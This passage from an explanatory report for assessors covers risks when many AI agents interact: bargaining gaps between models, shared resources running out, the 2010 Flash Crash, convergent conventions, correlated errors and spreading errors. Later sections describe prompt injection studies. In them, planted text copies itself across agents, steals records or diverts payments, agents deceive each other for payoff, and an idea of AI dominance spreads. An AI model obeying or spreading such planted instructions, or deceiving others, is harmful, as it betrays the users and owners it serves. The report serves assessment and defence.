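Agents can also disadvantage people in individual bargains, as in a December 2025 experiment where Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how to negotiate. The agents then bargained on the company's Slack without consulting anyone. In the run whose deals people honored by exchanging the actual goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

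Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The same people offered the same items in every version, so Anthropic could compare how the two models did with the same item.

Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. As a seller, Opus got $2.68 more for the same item, and as a buyer it paid $2.45 less. Someone who made one sale and one purchase through Haiku was therefore about $5 worse off, a quarter of the average price of about $20. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so tougher instructions did not appear to make up for a weaker model.

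Hardly anyone seems to have noticed a difference between Opus and Haiku. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, people rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, but this sample is too small to rule out that some of them sensed a difference.

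The participants traded with colleagues, and Anthropic gave each of them $100 to spend. People trading with strangers, with more at stake, might check prices more carefully. They might also face agents that businesses had tuned to exploit weaker ones, which nobody tried here.

Satisfaction surveys would miss this problem, so an assessor should compare the prices that different agents get for the same or similar items. A firm that has only its own records can rerun a sample of past negotiations with a stronger model in place of its agent. If the stronger model consistently gets better terms, the firm has been losing money.

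### Shared resources that run out

Several agents may draw on the same limited supply, such as a computing budget or a pool of appointments. Each one gains by taking a little more, but this leaves less for all of them. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) tests this situation directly with a set of simulations called GovSim. The best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

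In the fishing version, five agents share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide privately how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tonnes. If the stock falls below 5 tonnes, the fishery collapses. A run lasts up to 12 months.

Each agent can safely take 10 tonnes a month, since the 50 tonnes left will double back to 100. If each takes 11, the lake starts the second month with 90 tonnes, the third with 70 and the fourth with 30, which is less than the agents want to catch. One extra tonne each empties the lake in four months, though nothing seems wrong in the first.

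Piatti and colleagues found that the agents did better when they could talk to each other, and when the researchers told them what would happen if everyone caught as much as they planned to. Many of the models apparently failed because they did not work out the long-term effect of the whole group's catch, and they need not have been greedy.

That would suggest more capable models should solve the problem, and a 2025 replication by Curvo and colleagues partly supports this. Large models managed the resource with or without the hint about everyone doing the same, while small models needed it. In mixed groups, the stronger models influenced the weaker ones to behave more sustainably.

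In another 2025 experiment, *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had agents choose how much to contribute to a common fund that benefited everyone. Agents could also join a group whose members could pay to punish or reward each other. OpenAI's o1 models, which reason at length before they answer, cooperated much less than some conventional models. This result differs from the lake study's but doesn't directly contradict it, because contributing to a fund is not the same as sharing a lake. Better reasoning can help an agent foresee the group's collapse, but it can also help the agent see that it would gain by letting others contribute. Neither study tested the models that companies use in late 2026, so an assessor should test the actual agents with the actual resource.

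The number to watch is the group's total use divided by the amount replenished in the same period. In the lake, the agents that take 11 tonnes each remove 55 in the first month while only 45 grow back, a ratio of 1.22. If the ratio stays above 1, the supply will eventually run out. You could not detect this from any single agent's record, because taking 11 tonnes looks much like taking 10.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

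Automated trading can leave a market with almost no buyers within minutes. On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as fast. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulate US markets in shares and futures, reconstructed the events in a joint report that September. The first stage of the crash took place mostly in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

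1. Markets were nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 pm, the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had fallen by more than half since the morning.
2. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its other investments. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price.
3. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts. They normally hold very little for long, so by 2:41 they were selling too.
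4. With few other buyers around, they traded the same contracts back and forth. This raised the trading volume, and the fund's program responded by selling faster.
5. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell 1.7% in about 15 seconds.
6. At 2:45:28, the exchange's software automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. When it resumed, buyers returned and the price began to recover.
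7. Many firms' programs had meanwhile stopped trading individual shares because prices were moving so sharply. With hardly any genuine orders left, some shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

The fund's program used volume to judge how much the market could absorb. This usually works because high volume tends to mean many buyers. But if the same contracts change hands twice as often, volume doubles with no new buyers, and the program sells twice as fast. The program's own sales also added to the volume it was responding to. It sold its contracts in about 20 minutes. The fund had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar number, using a mix of manual and automated trading that took price and time into account.

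The regulators' account has critics, and it was incomplete. It left out Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom US authorities charged in 2015 with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Bringing those charges took five years, even though the market records every order. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to fraud and to this kind of deception, known as spoofing. How much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

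The Flash Crash was close to an outcome that no party controlled. Nobody intended it, and no firm could have foreseen it from its own program alone. The exchange halted the fall in E-minis by pausing trading, but regulators introduced a similar pause for individual shares, called a circuit breaker, only after the crash. Exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

The warning sign that afternoon was rising volume combined with a shrinking number of waiting buyers. More generally, an assessor should look for any agent that acts faster in response to a number that its own actions push up. A simple test is to multiply the responses around the loop, as with the two booksellers. If 100 extra sales by one agent cause others to respond in ways that make the first agent sell over 100 more, the loop will accelerate until something stops it.

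### What regulators say about AI trading agents

The trading programs of 2010 followed fixed rules. Regulators have since begun to consider what might happen if programs that learn, or that use language models, take over some of the trading. Most of what they have published is about the future.

They have observed something more modest. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, which represents the world's market regulators, reported in March 2025 that firms were using AI in algorithmic trading, investment research and automated advice. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Those figures cover all kinds of financial work, not just trading, and AI has changed a lot in the two years since, so the autonomous share may now be much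 higher. Regulators may not know the current share, because the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, found in October 2025 that most authorities were at an early stage of tracking AI use and lacked comparable data.

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that periods of market stress are profitable and act to make them more likely, though it did not report a case of this. It also worried that firms using similar models could react alike and deepen a sell-off. Gary Gensler had earlier raised the concern, while chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, that trading programs might learn to cooperate at other investors' expense. According to Fish and colleagues, he was drawing on work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, whose simulated traders used Q-learning and sustained profits above the competitive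 level. Like Calvano and colleagues' pricing experiment, this is evidence from a simulation, and it is uncertain how well either result carries over to real markets.

A firm can test for this before regulators settle it. Before letting an AI agent trade, the firm can replay a day like 6 May 2010 in a simulation where the agent's own orders move the price, and measure how much the agent sells for each further 1% that the price falls. An agent that sells more at every step would add to a crash, and several of them could start one. Replaying fixed, recorded prices would not reveal this because it would leave out the feedback from the agent's orders to the price.

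## Check for shared conventions and shared errors

Agents with no conflict of interest can still produce a result that nobody chose, because they copy one another or because they are alike to begin with. Copying can create a *convention*, a shared way of acting that persists because each agent expects the others to follow it. When many agents depend on the same or similar models, they form a *monoculture* and make the same mistakes. Keeping agents apart prevents copying but does not fix a monoculture. An assessor can tell the two apart by recording each agent's answer before and after it sees the other agents' answers.

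### How a group settles on a name

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (published in *Science Advances* in 2025), had language models play a *naming game*. In the main version, the population is 24 copies of one model. Two agents, picked at random, each choose a letter from the same list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. It is instructed to maximise its own points and is not told about a wider population.

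Agents that choose at random match 10% of the time and lose an average of 35 points per interaction (0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 50). With three of the four models tested, the whole population used one letter by about round 15, so every agent gained 100 points per interaction. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement at a similar speed.

The example below uses a simple version with only two letters, Q and M. The pairings are invented, but Ashery and colleagues measured the probabilities for Llama 3.1, a model from Meta.

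1. Agent 1 plays Q and agent 2 plays M, so both lose points. Agents 3 and 4 both play M and gain points.
2. An agent that has just failed usually switches to its partner's letter. Agent 1 switches to M (a 95% chance) and agent 2 to Q (over 99%), while agents 3 and 4 stay with M (99%). Agent 1 now meets agent 3 and succeeds. Agent 2 meets agent 4 and both fail.
3. Agent 2 has failed once with each letter and goes back to M (85%). Agent 4 has had one success and one failure with M, and tries Q (84%). Agents 1 and 3 are almost certain to play M again.

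Three of the four agents will probably play M in the third round. Agent 4 will probably fail with Q, so it will also have a reason to return to M.

If we swap every Q and M in this story, agent 2 fails with Q and then with M. A model with no preference between the letters would go back to Q 85% of the time, but Llama 3.1 does so only 45% of the time. It shows no such preference in its first choice, when its memory is empty. It chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 such trials, which is indistinguishable from a coin toss. Over the most likely histories, the average share of M is 48.7% at the second choice and 56.3% at the third. Almost four-fifths of the tilt toward M at the third choice comes from agents that have failed twice. Agents then encounter M more often, succeed with it and keep playing it.

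Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias that individual agents do not show. That is true of agents with an empty memory, but a tester could find the cause in a single agent by giving it the right histories. Since nobody knows in practice which histories matter beforehand, it is easier to run the whole group many times from a blank start, count how often each convention wins, and compare the result with single agents' first choices.

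### How many agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also started populations in full agreement on one letter and added *committed* agents that always played the other. An earlier experiment with human groups had found that a committed minority of about 25% could change everyone's behaviour. Among the models, the threshold varied widely. In a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent (2%) was enough to overturn the weaker letter. Overturning a convention among Llama 2 agents could take committed agents making up 67% of the population. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

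A threshold measured on one model is therefore weak evidence about the threshold for another model, or for a different convention in the same model. An assessor can add committed agents one at a time to a copy of the real population and note when the rest switch. If one or two are enough, anyone who controls a couple of accounts may be able to change how the whole group behaves.

The game leaves out most of what makes real conventions contentious. Nobody is worse off under M than under Q, whereas a standard cancellation fee benefits some firms at the expense of others, who have a reason to resist it. The agents are copies of one model and meet at random rather than through a network of regular contacts. The sample prompt also describes 100 rounds with a single "Player 2", so copying the last move makes more sense than it would if the agent knew its partners kept changing. Lee, Bu and colleagues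 (2026) argue in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* that the agents are too alike, and their interactions too simple, for the population to count as a society.

Conventions also make cooperation possible. The agents in the game went from losing 35 points per interaction to gaining 100, and a shared meaning of "deadline" would have prevented the dispute over the late servers. A convention is a problem when it harms someone and no one can change it.

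### When agents defer to each other

Agents can also copy each other's judgements, which is riskier because a judgement can be wrong. Lee and colleagues cite experiments in which agents changed their choices when they were unsure and their peers seemed confident.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured when exchanging arguments helps. They gave ten copies of a small Llama model questions based on common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer. A single agent was right 70% of the time. When nine honest agents debated with one that was told to mislead them, the group was right 74% of the time. With one honest agent and nine misleading ones, it was right 44% of the time. When the agents instead placed bets and saw only the market price, the group was right 68% of the time with one misleading agent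 and 60% with nine. Debate was therefore more accurate than betting when most agents were honest, and less accurate when most were misleading.

Most of the agents' shared error was present even without contact between them. Begin and colleagues measured the correlation between the agents' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they always fail on the same questions. The correlation was 0.70 among honest agents in the market, but it was already 0.59 when the same model answered each question alone.

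### Different suppliers, the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that buying models from several suppliers helps a company avoid shared errors less than one would hope. On one public leaderboard, which covered 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On another public leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random picks.

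More accurate models had more similar errors, even if they came from different companies. A supplier's name can also be misleading. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) similarly reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions.

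Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors could affect job applicants when 20 firms each interview the top quarter of the same pool. If the firms ranked applicants independently, only 0.3% would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, but no single firm could have seen that the others were rejecting the same people.

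Monoculture also had a benefit. In a second simulation, each firm could hire one person and applicants could choose between offers. When every firm used the same model, the people who got jobs ended up with employers they liked better, because the applicants it rated highest had several offers to choose from. The firms did worse, since they were less likely to hire the best applicants.

### Similar answers to open questions

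When a question has no correct answer, researchers have to measure similarity instead of error. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sent each of 25 models 100 open-ended requests, repeating each request 50 times. They scored how similar the answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote word-for-word identical mottos for a social media page.

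Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. Answers to unrelated requests score about 0.11, which Jiang and colleagues offer only as a reference for the scale. But two answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when their ideas are quite different, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceed 0.8, compared with 61% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs under a setting meant to increase variety. A real effect therefore remains, but it is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

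In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the metaphors for time mentioned a river. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody has collected a reliable set of human answers to compare with the models' answers. Similar wording is a poor guide to risk anyway, because two agents can both approve a fraudulent payment and explain the decision in completely different words.

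### Why 100 agents can count as three

Averaging independent estimates makes the result more reliable because their errors partly cancel out. Correlated errors cancel out less. If each pair of agents has a correlation r between its errors, the variance of the average of n estimates is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times the variance of one. With independent estimates it would be 1/n. The group is therefore worth

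effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent agents. For 100 agents with a correlation of 0.3, this is 100/30.7, or about 3. Ten such agents already count as 2.7, and no number of them can count as more than 1/r, or 3.3. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.1 count as 5.3, so less similar agents are worth more than extra ones.

The same arithmetic applies to safety checks. If two agents each miss 10% of fraudulent payments and their misses are independent, both will miss 1% of those payments. If their misses have a correlation of 0.3, both will miss 3.7% (0.1² + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9). The second agent still helps, but a manager who assumes independence will expect less than a third as much fraud to get through as actually does. More agents also mean more connections. If 100 agents can all read and edit one file, they have 9,900 one-way links but provide only about three independent opinions.

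*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and they were wrong on 29 of those. If models of this accuracy erred independently, a unanimous answer would almost never be wrong. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best model alone scored 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the vote did worse than the best model alone, scoring 77.7% against 84.2%.

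Other groups report similar results. *SynthAVE* (2026) covers 21 judges of e-commerce data, some of which are the same model with different prompts. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) uses questions like Kohli's.

| Group | Study | Counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 9 models from 7 families | Kohli | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt | *SynthAVE* | 2.6 |
| 32 models | Li and colleagues | 2.0 to 2.2 |
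| 10 copies of one small model | Begin and colleagues | 1.4 |
| 40 copies of one small model | Begin and colleagues | 1.5 |

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the fair objection that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent ones, and that some questions are harder than others. Suppose agents get 5% of easy questions and 45% of hard ones wrong, with equal numbers of each, and are otherwise independent. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.21, so by the formula, no group of them is equivalent to more than about five independent agents. Yet if each question has two possible answers, a majority of 1,001 such agents would be right almost every time. If the agents got 55% of the hard questions wrong instead, the majority would be wrong on nearly all of them.

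Question difficulty explains only a little of Kohli's result. Grouping the questions by how much people disagreed about them accounted for about 7% of the gap between the panel and one with independent errors on the main test, or 14% with finer groups. Human annotators' errors were also correlated, though their effective number was higher, between 4.0 and 5.8.

An assessor can calculate the effective number from a few hundred past cases with known outcomes. Counting the cases in which every agent failed is also useful, because no vote can catch those failures.

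### Whether different prompts or data restore variety

Giving copies of a model different prompts can make them slightly less correlated. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model separate roles, such as sceptic or subject expert. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy, so the ten copies were equivalent to 2.1 independent agents instead of 1.6. Mixing two model families raised the figure to between 2.2 and 2.3. In *SynthAVE*, judges from different families were also less correlated (0.34) than judges from the same family (0.53).

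Including weaker models can make a panel more varied and slightly more accurate when the strongest models duplicate each other. Li and colleagues found such duplication in panels of the five or seven judges that were most accurate individually. They replaced at most two members of each panel, removing models ranked in the top six out of 32 and adding models ranked 15th or lower. Their measure of variety rose by 25% to 56%, and accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points.

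Responses can become more varied by some measures without becoming usefully more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked for unexpected metaphors, similarity scores fell and the most common idea became less dominant. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be due to chance.

Some of the similarity comes from training that a company buying a model can't undo. In one family of open models, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 after developers trained the model on which answers people preferred. The company can still control what information its agents receive. If one agent checks an invoice against the purchase order and another checks it against the warehouse's delivery record, a single false entry is less likely to mislead both. The experiments above did not test this, because all their agents received the same questions.

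### Agents that prefer machine-written text

A shared bias can also affect people who have no agent. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two descriptions of the same product, research paper or film, one written by a person and one by a language model. Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* and reported that models chose the machine-written product descriptions 26 to 59 percentage points more often than human judges did. The models picked GPT-4's descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time.

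Żatuchin also checked whether each model favoured its own writing. The average advantage was 1.9 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be none. The models seem to favour machine-written text whichever model wrote it. A seller can therefore probably use any good model to rewrite a listing, and a buyer who switches to another supplier's agent probably won't escape the bias.

If these preferences carried over to a real market, a seller who wrote their own product description would win 5% to 23% of sales against an identical product described by GPT-4. Without the bias, each would win about half. Laurito and colleagues warn that the cost of using a language model could become a "tax" on taking part in the market. People would be worse off still if the best models were available only to certain companies' agents. Baronchelli extends the concern to job applications and proposals,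 where people may have good reasons to use their own words.

The experiment made models choose between equivalent items without prices or reviews, and most of those models are now old. For research papers, the human judges in the 2024 preprint also preferred GPT-4's abstracts, so the model may have written better ones. In the runs where Żatuchin could check, a model typically decided about 40% of items based only on the order of the descriptions.

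A company can test its purchasing agent with pairs like these, shown in both orders, and compare the agent's choices with its staff's. If the agent favours machine-written text, the company could convert every offer into the same list of features before the agent sees it. Żatuchin cites a study by Chen and colleagues of a related bias, models' preference for their own answers. Rewriting both answers in one style reduced that preference by a third to a half.

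### What agents did on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, let researchers look for mutual influence outside the laboratory. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found much activity but "interaction without influence". Agents ignored feedback from the community and did not adapt to the agents they dealt with. Their writing seemed to depend on their underlying model or initial prompt. No agent stayed influential for long, and the agents disagreed about which of them were important.

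Their network still looked highly social. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that two agents in contact with the same third agent were more likely to be in contact with each other than people were in almost any human network used for comparison. A map of who replied to whom would therefore have greatly overstated how much the agents influenced each other.

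This seems to contradict the naming game, in which agents copied their partners within a few rounds. One likely reason is that the game rewarded agents for matching, while Moltbook had no comparable reward for agreement. Marketplaces reward agreement because a deal requires both sides to accept the same terms, so conventions may form more easily there than Moltbook suggests.

It is also unclear how much of the activity on Moltbook came from agents acting on their own. The average owner had dozens of agents, so a few people could make an idea look popular. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. A striking post was therefore weak evidence of what an agent would do unprompted.

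Even if the accounts are honest, observers cannot tell just by watching such a site whether agents copy each other, because two agents built on the same model may write alike without reading each other's posts. The operator could find out by hiding a random selection of posts from some agents and comparing their writing with that of agents that saw every post.

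## Check how far an error or a planted instruction can spread

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agents all stop buying from one supplier because they wrongly treat it as bankrupt. One agent may have misread an old news story and passed on its mistake. A rival may have hidden text on a web page instructing one agent to drop the supplier and get the others to do the same. Or another supplier's agent may have lied in a negotiation to win the order.

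Each of these could cause a *cascade*, the spread of an error, instruction or action from one agent to many. The manufacturer's logs might look much the same in every case, but the remedies differ. A check against the company register would expose the mistake and the lie, but it wouldn't catch hidden text that makes no factual claim and only tells agents to send the supplier list elsewhere. A lie also needs a penalty, because a seller that profits from lying will probably try again.

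Agents can mislead each other even if nobody tells them to. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies chains of agents in which one agent has private information and can raise its own payoff by omitting, distorting or inventing details. Later agents act on the false report, so the work appears to go smoothly.

### Why a language model can obey text it was only meant to read

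A language model receives its owner's instructions, the user's request and a web page it has to summarise as one sequence of text. Its developers trained it to follow instructions, and an instruction on the web page can look like one from the owner. Developers can label each part and train the model to give the owner's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency that unusual wording can defeat. In *prompt injection*, someone places text where an agent will read it, so that the agent treats it as an instruction.

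Databases once had a similar weakness, which let people slip commands into web forms. Programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately. Language models don't separate the two as cleanly, partly because agents often need to act on what they read. For example, an assistant that arranges meetings has to act on some of the requests in emails.

*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) is an early account of how planted text can copy itself from agent to agent within one system. A few months earlier, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi had described an "AI worm" that spread between different people's email assistants. In Lee and Tiwari's version, the text makes an agent abandon its task, do something for the attacker and repeat the text in its output, which the next agent reads. The attack can therefore combine the abilities of several agents. In their data-theft test, one agent could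 read outside documents, another could read personal records and a third could write code to send data out. None of them could steal the records alone, but the planted text carried the records from one agent to the next.

Lee and Tiwari tested how planted instructions spread through chains of GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents, using 120 user requests. The attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation than when every agent saw all of it. With only partial views, instructions that did not copy themselves had trouble getting past two agents. GPT-4o was better at ignoring the planted instructions, which was apparently the reason for 66% of failed attacks on GPT-4o but only 9% of those on GPT-3.5. However, the attack worked better overall on GPT-4o, the more capable model, because GPT-3.5 often garbled the instructions or failed to carry them out.

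They also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent affected at the start. The text reached all 10 agents after an average of 4.7 rounds and all 50 after about 11, so a town five times as large took little more than twice as long. The text spread this far only when it also got the model that ranks the agents' memories to rate it as highly important. Otherwise the agents stopped retrieving it, and it died out after three rounds.

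### Newer experiments on spread

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can persuade each other to adopt an idea and pass it on. They had a language model rewrite the most successful texts over several generations. In one setting, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them started with the idea. A harmless idea, love of whales, spread among Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, which began writing software to translate whale calls. A harmful idea, that AI should dominate people, spread among Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen agents but not among GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Haiku 4.5 agents. Ideas spread much less when the first agent could contact only one other, because they could reach the rest only through that agent.

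In another setting, agents met briefly in pairs and afterwards kept only what they had saved in files. Some texts survived ten such meetings in a row, though their content often changed. A message about American dominance turned into one about the computer system the agents ran on. Texts that included an instruction to copy them exactly changed less.

How often agents passed the text on depended heavily on where they saved it. Agents that copied it into a file that the software adds to their standing instructions at every start passed it on in 55% of meetings. Agents that saved it elsewhere passed it on in only 17%, mostly because they did not try. More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread texts that asked for an action, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to affect as the smaller Haiku 4.5.

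Honest errors can spread as well. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the first agent in each of six agent frameworks a plausible but outdated notice about a data source. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on it, even in some systems where one agent was assigned to review the work. This result probably overstates the danger of an ordinary mistake, because the researchers put the notice in the agent's own instructions, which it has good reason to trust. A false claim stated plainly in a message rarely reached the final product in most settings, but one presented as company policy or an urgent security fix got through in 77% to 100% of runs on five frameworks.

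How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts and how the agents are connected. In LangGraph, one of these frameworks, a supervising agent exchanges messages with several workers. An error that started with the supervisor reached every agent, while one that started with a worker had an infection rate of 9.7%. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) reports the same pattern for false statements among Gemini agents, and reports that true information also spreads better from the centre. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026), false claims spread least when the agents formed a ring and most when a few hubs connected everyone.

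Position also affects how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated 10,000 agents in a network with a few highly connected members. The median share needed was 3% of the population when the stubborn agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they were at the edge.

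Discussion does not reliably correct an error. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a false passage to one, two or all of three debating agents. With one misinformed agent, debate was no more accurate than a majority vote among agents that never talked. On moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points less accurate, because the misinformed agent sometimes won over agents that would have outvoted it. That agent disagreed more often, which gave it more chances to change an answer, but it was not especially persuasive. When most of the agents were misinformed, debate was up to 24 points more accurate than voting.

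### Calculating whether a problem will grow

A problem grows if each affected agent affects more than one other on average:

average = agents reached × chance of affecting each

If each affected agent reaches 8 others and affects each with probability 0.2, the average is 1.6. One case leads to 1.6 more, those lead to 2.56, and the tenth step adds about 110. By then there are roughly 290 cases in all. With 4 contacts, the average is 0.8 and the problem fades. The expected total, including the first case, is

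1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

Even an average of 1.6 does not guarantee a large cascade. The first agent has a 17% chance of affecting none of its 8 contacts (0.8⁸), and the spread dies out by chance at that step or later in about 30% of cases. A single test that shows no spread is therefore weak evidence of safety. Five independent tests would all miss the problem only about 0.2% of the time. Growth also slows as more of the agents being reached are already affected. In a large population with random contacts, the spread stops at about 64% of the agents.

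At the 55% rate in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment, an agent has to meet only two new agents for the average to exceed 1 (2 × 0.55 = 1.1). At 17%, it has to meet six.

Xie and colleagues use a version in which agents can also recover. If every agent hears from k others, an error grows at first when

k × chance of adoption per round > chance of recovery per round

In networks where agents broadcast to each other, the estimated chance that an error spreads across a link is 0.37, and the estimated chance that an agent corrects it is 0.025. At these rates, the error would spread even if each agent had only one link, so cutting contacts from 8 to 4 would slow it without stopping it. Agents in such a system need a better way to correct errors.

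Shared memory can increase the number of agents an error reaches. If 100 agents share a file and one writes a false entry, the other 99 can read it. At a 20% chance each, about 20 of them are affected at the first reading. If each later reading carries a separate 20% chance, five readings affect 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Restarting an affected agent then helps only briefly, because it will read the file again. Screening the memory may not be enough either. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) found that toxic material still influenced agents after a classifier had rated the stored memory as clean. The web can spread errors in the same way as a shared file. In the simulation in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), an honest agent that accepts a false claim can publish an article supporting it, and other agents may later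 find that article in a search.

When agents use the same model, their contacts can't be treated as separate chances for a planted text to work. Suppose the probability is 0.2 because one text in five works on that model, and works every time. That one text could spread to the whole population, even though with 4 contacts each affected agent still affects only 0.8 others on average, which looks safe. If the agents were divided equally among five models and a text worked on only one of them, it could never affect more than a fifth of the agents.

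### Dishonest sellers in a simulated marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that Microsoft built to study how agents buy from other agents. Each customer has an agent that searches for businesses, asks them questions and pays. Each business has an agent that answers and makes offers. In one version the customers want Mexican food and amenities such as outdoor seating, and in another they want to hire contractors. To the customer, a purchase is worth twice the average price if it meets every requirement and nothing otherwise. The larger market had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

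The researchers added dishonest text to business descriptions, including invented awards or reviews, false warnings about competitors, and planted instructions to choose the business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of the text, though Gemini was somewhat vulnerable to the more forceful instructions in the restaurant market. Planted instructions often diverted all payments from GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and a small Qwen model. These models also paid dishonest businesses more when the text used ordinary sales tricks.

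Models that resisted lies still compared offers poorly. Every model favoured the first offer it received, choosing it at least 60% of the time, and Sonnet 4.5 chose it every time in some tests. GPT-4.1 came closest to comparing offers, but when choosing contractors it still took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A business could therefore gain more by responding faster than by lowering its price.

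Customers' total benefit also fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of 3, by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned.

A marketplace could reduce the reward for speed by collecting offers for a minute and delivering them together in random order. This might work with the stronger models, which showed little preference for any position in the search results. But nobody in the study tried it, and the models date from 2025. The software is open source, so a marketplace can run the same tests with the agents its customers use now.

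### How a few agents can shift a price, a ranking or a vote

Manipulating a few agents can change the result for everyone if the rest respond to them as designed. Suppose ten sellers' agents charge $100 for the same product and always match the lowest price. If someone tricks one into listing it at $60, the other nine drop to $60 as well.

A ranking can magnify an even smaller change. Suppose two identical products are tied in total sales. Each day, 80 agents buy whichever product ranks first, and another 20 choose for themselves and split evenly between the two. One manipulated purchase breaks the tie, and from then on the leading product sells 90 a day and the other sells 10.

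In a close vote, a few faulty agents can change the result even if no other agents copy them. If 101 agents would have split 52 to 49, two faulty votes are enough to reverse the result. Someone who inspected one of those agents at random would have a 98% chance of picking one that worked properly.

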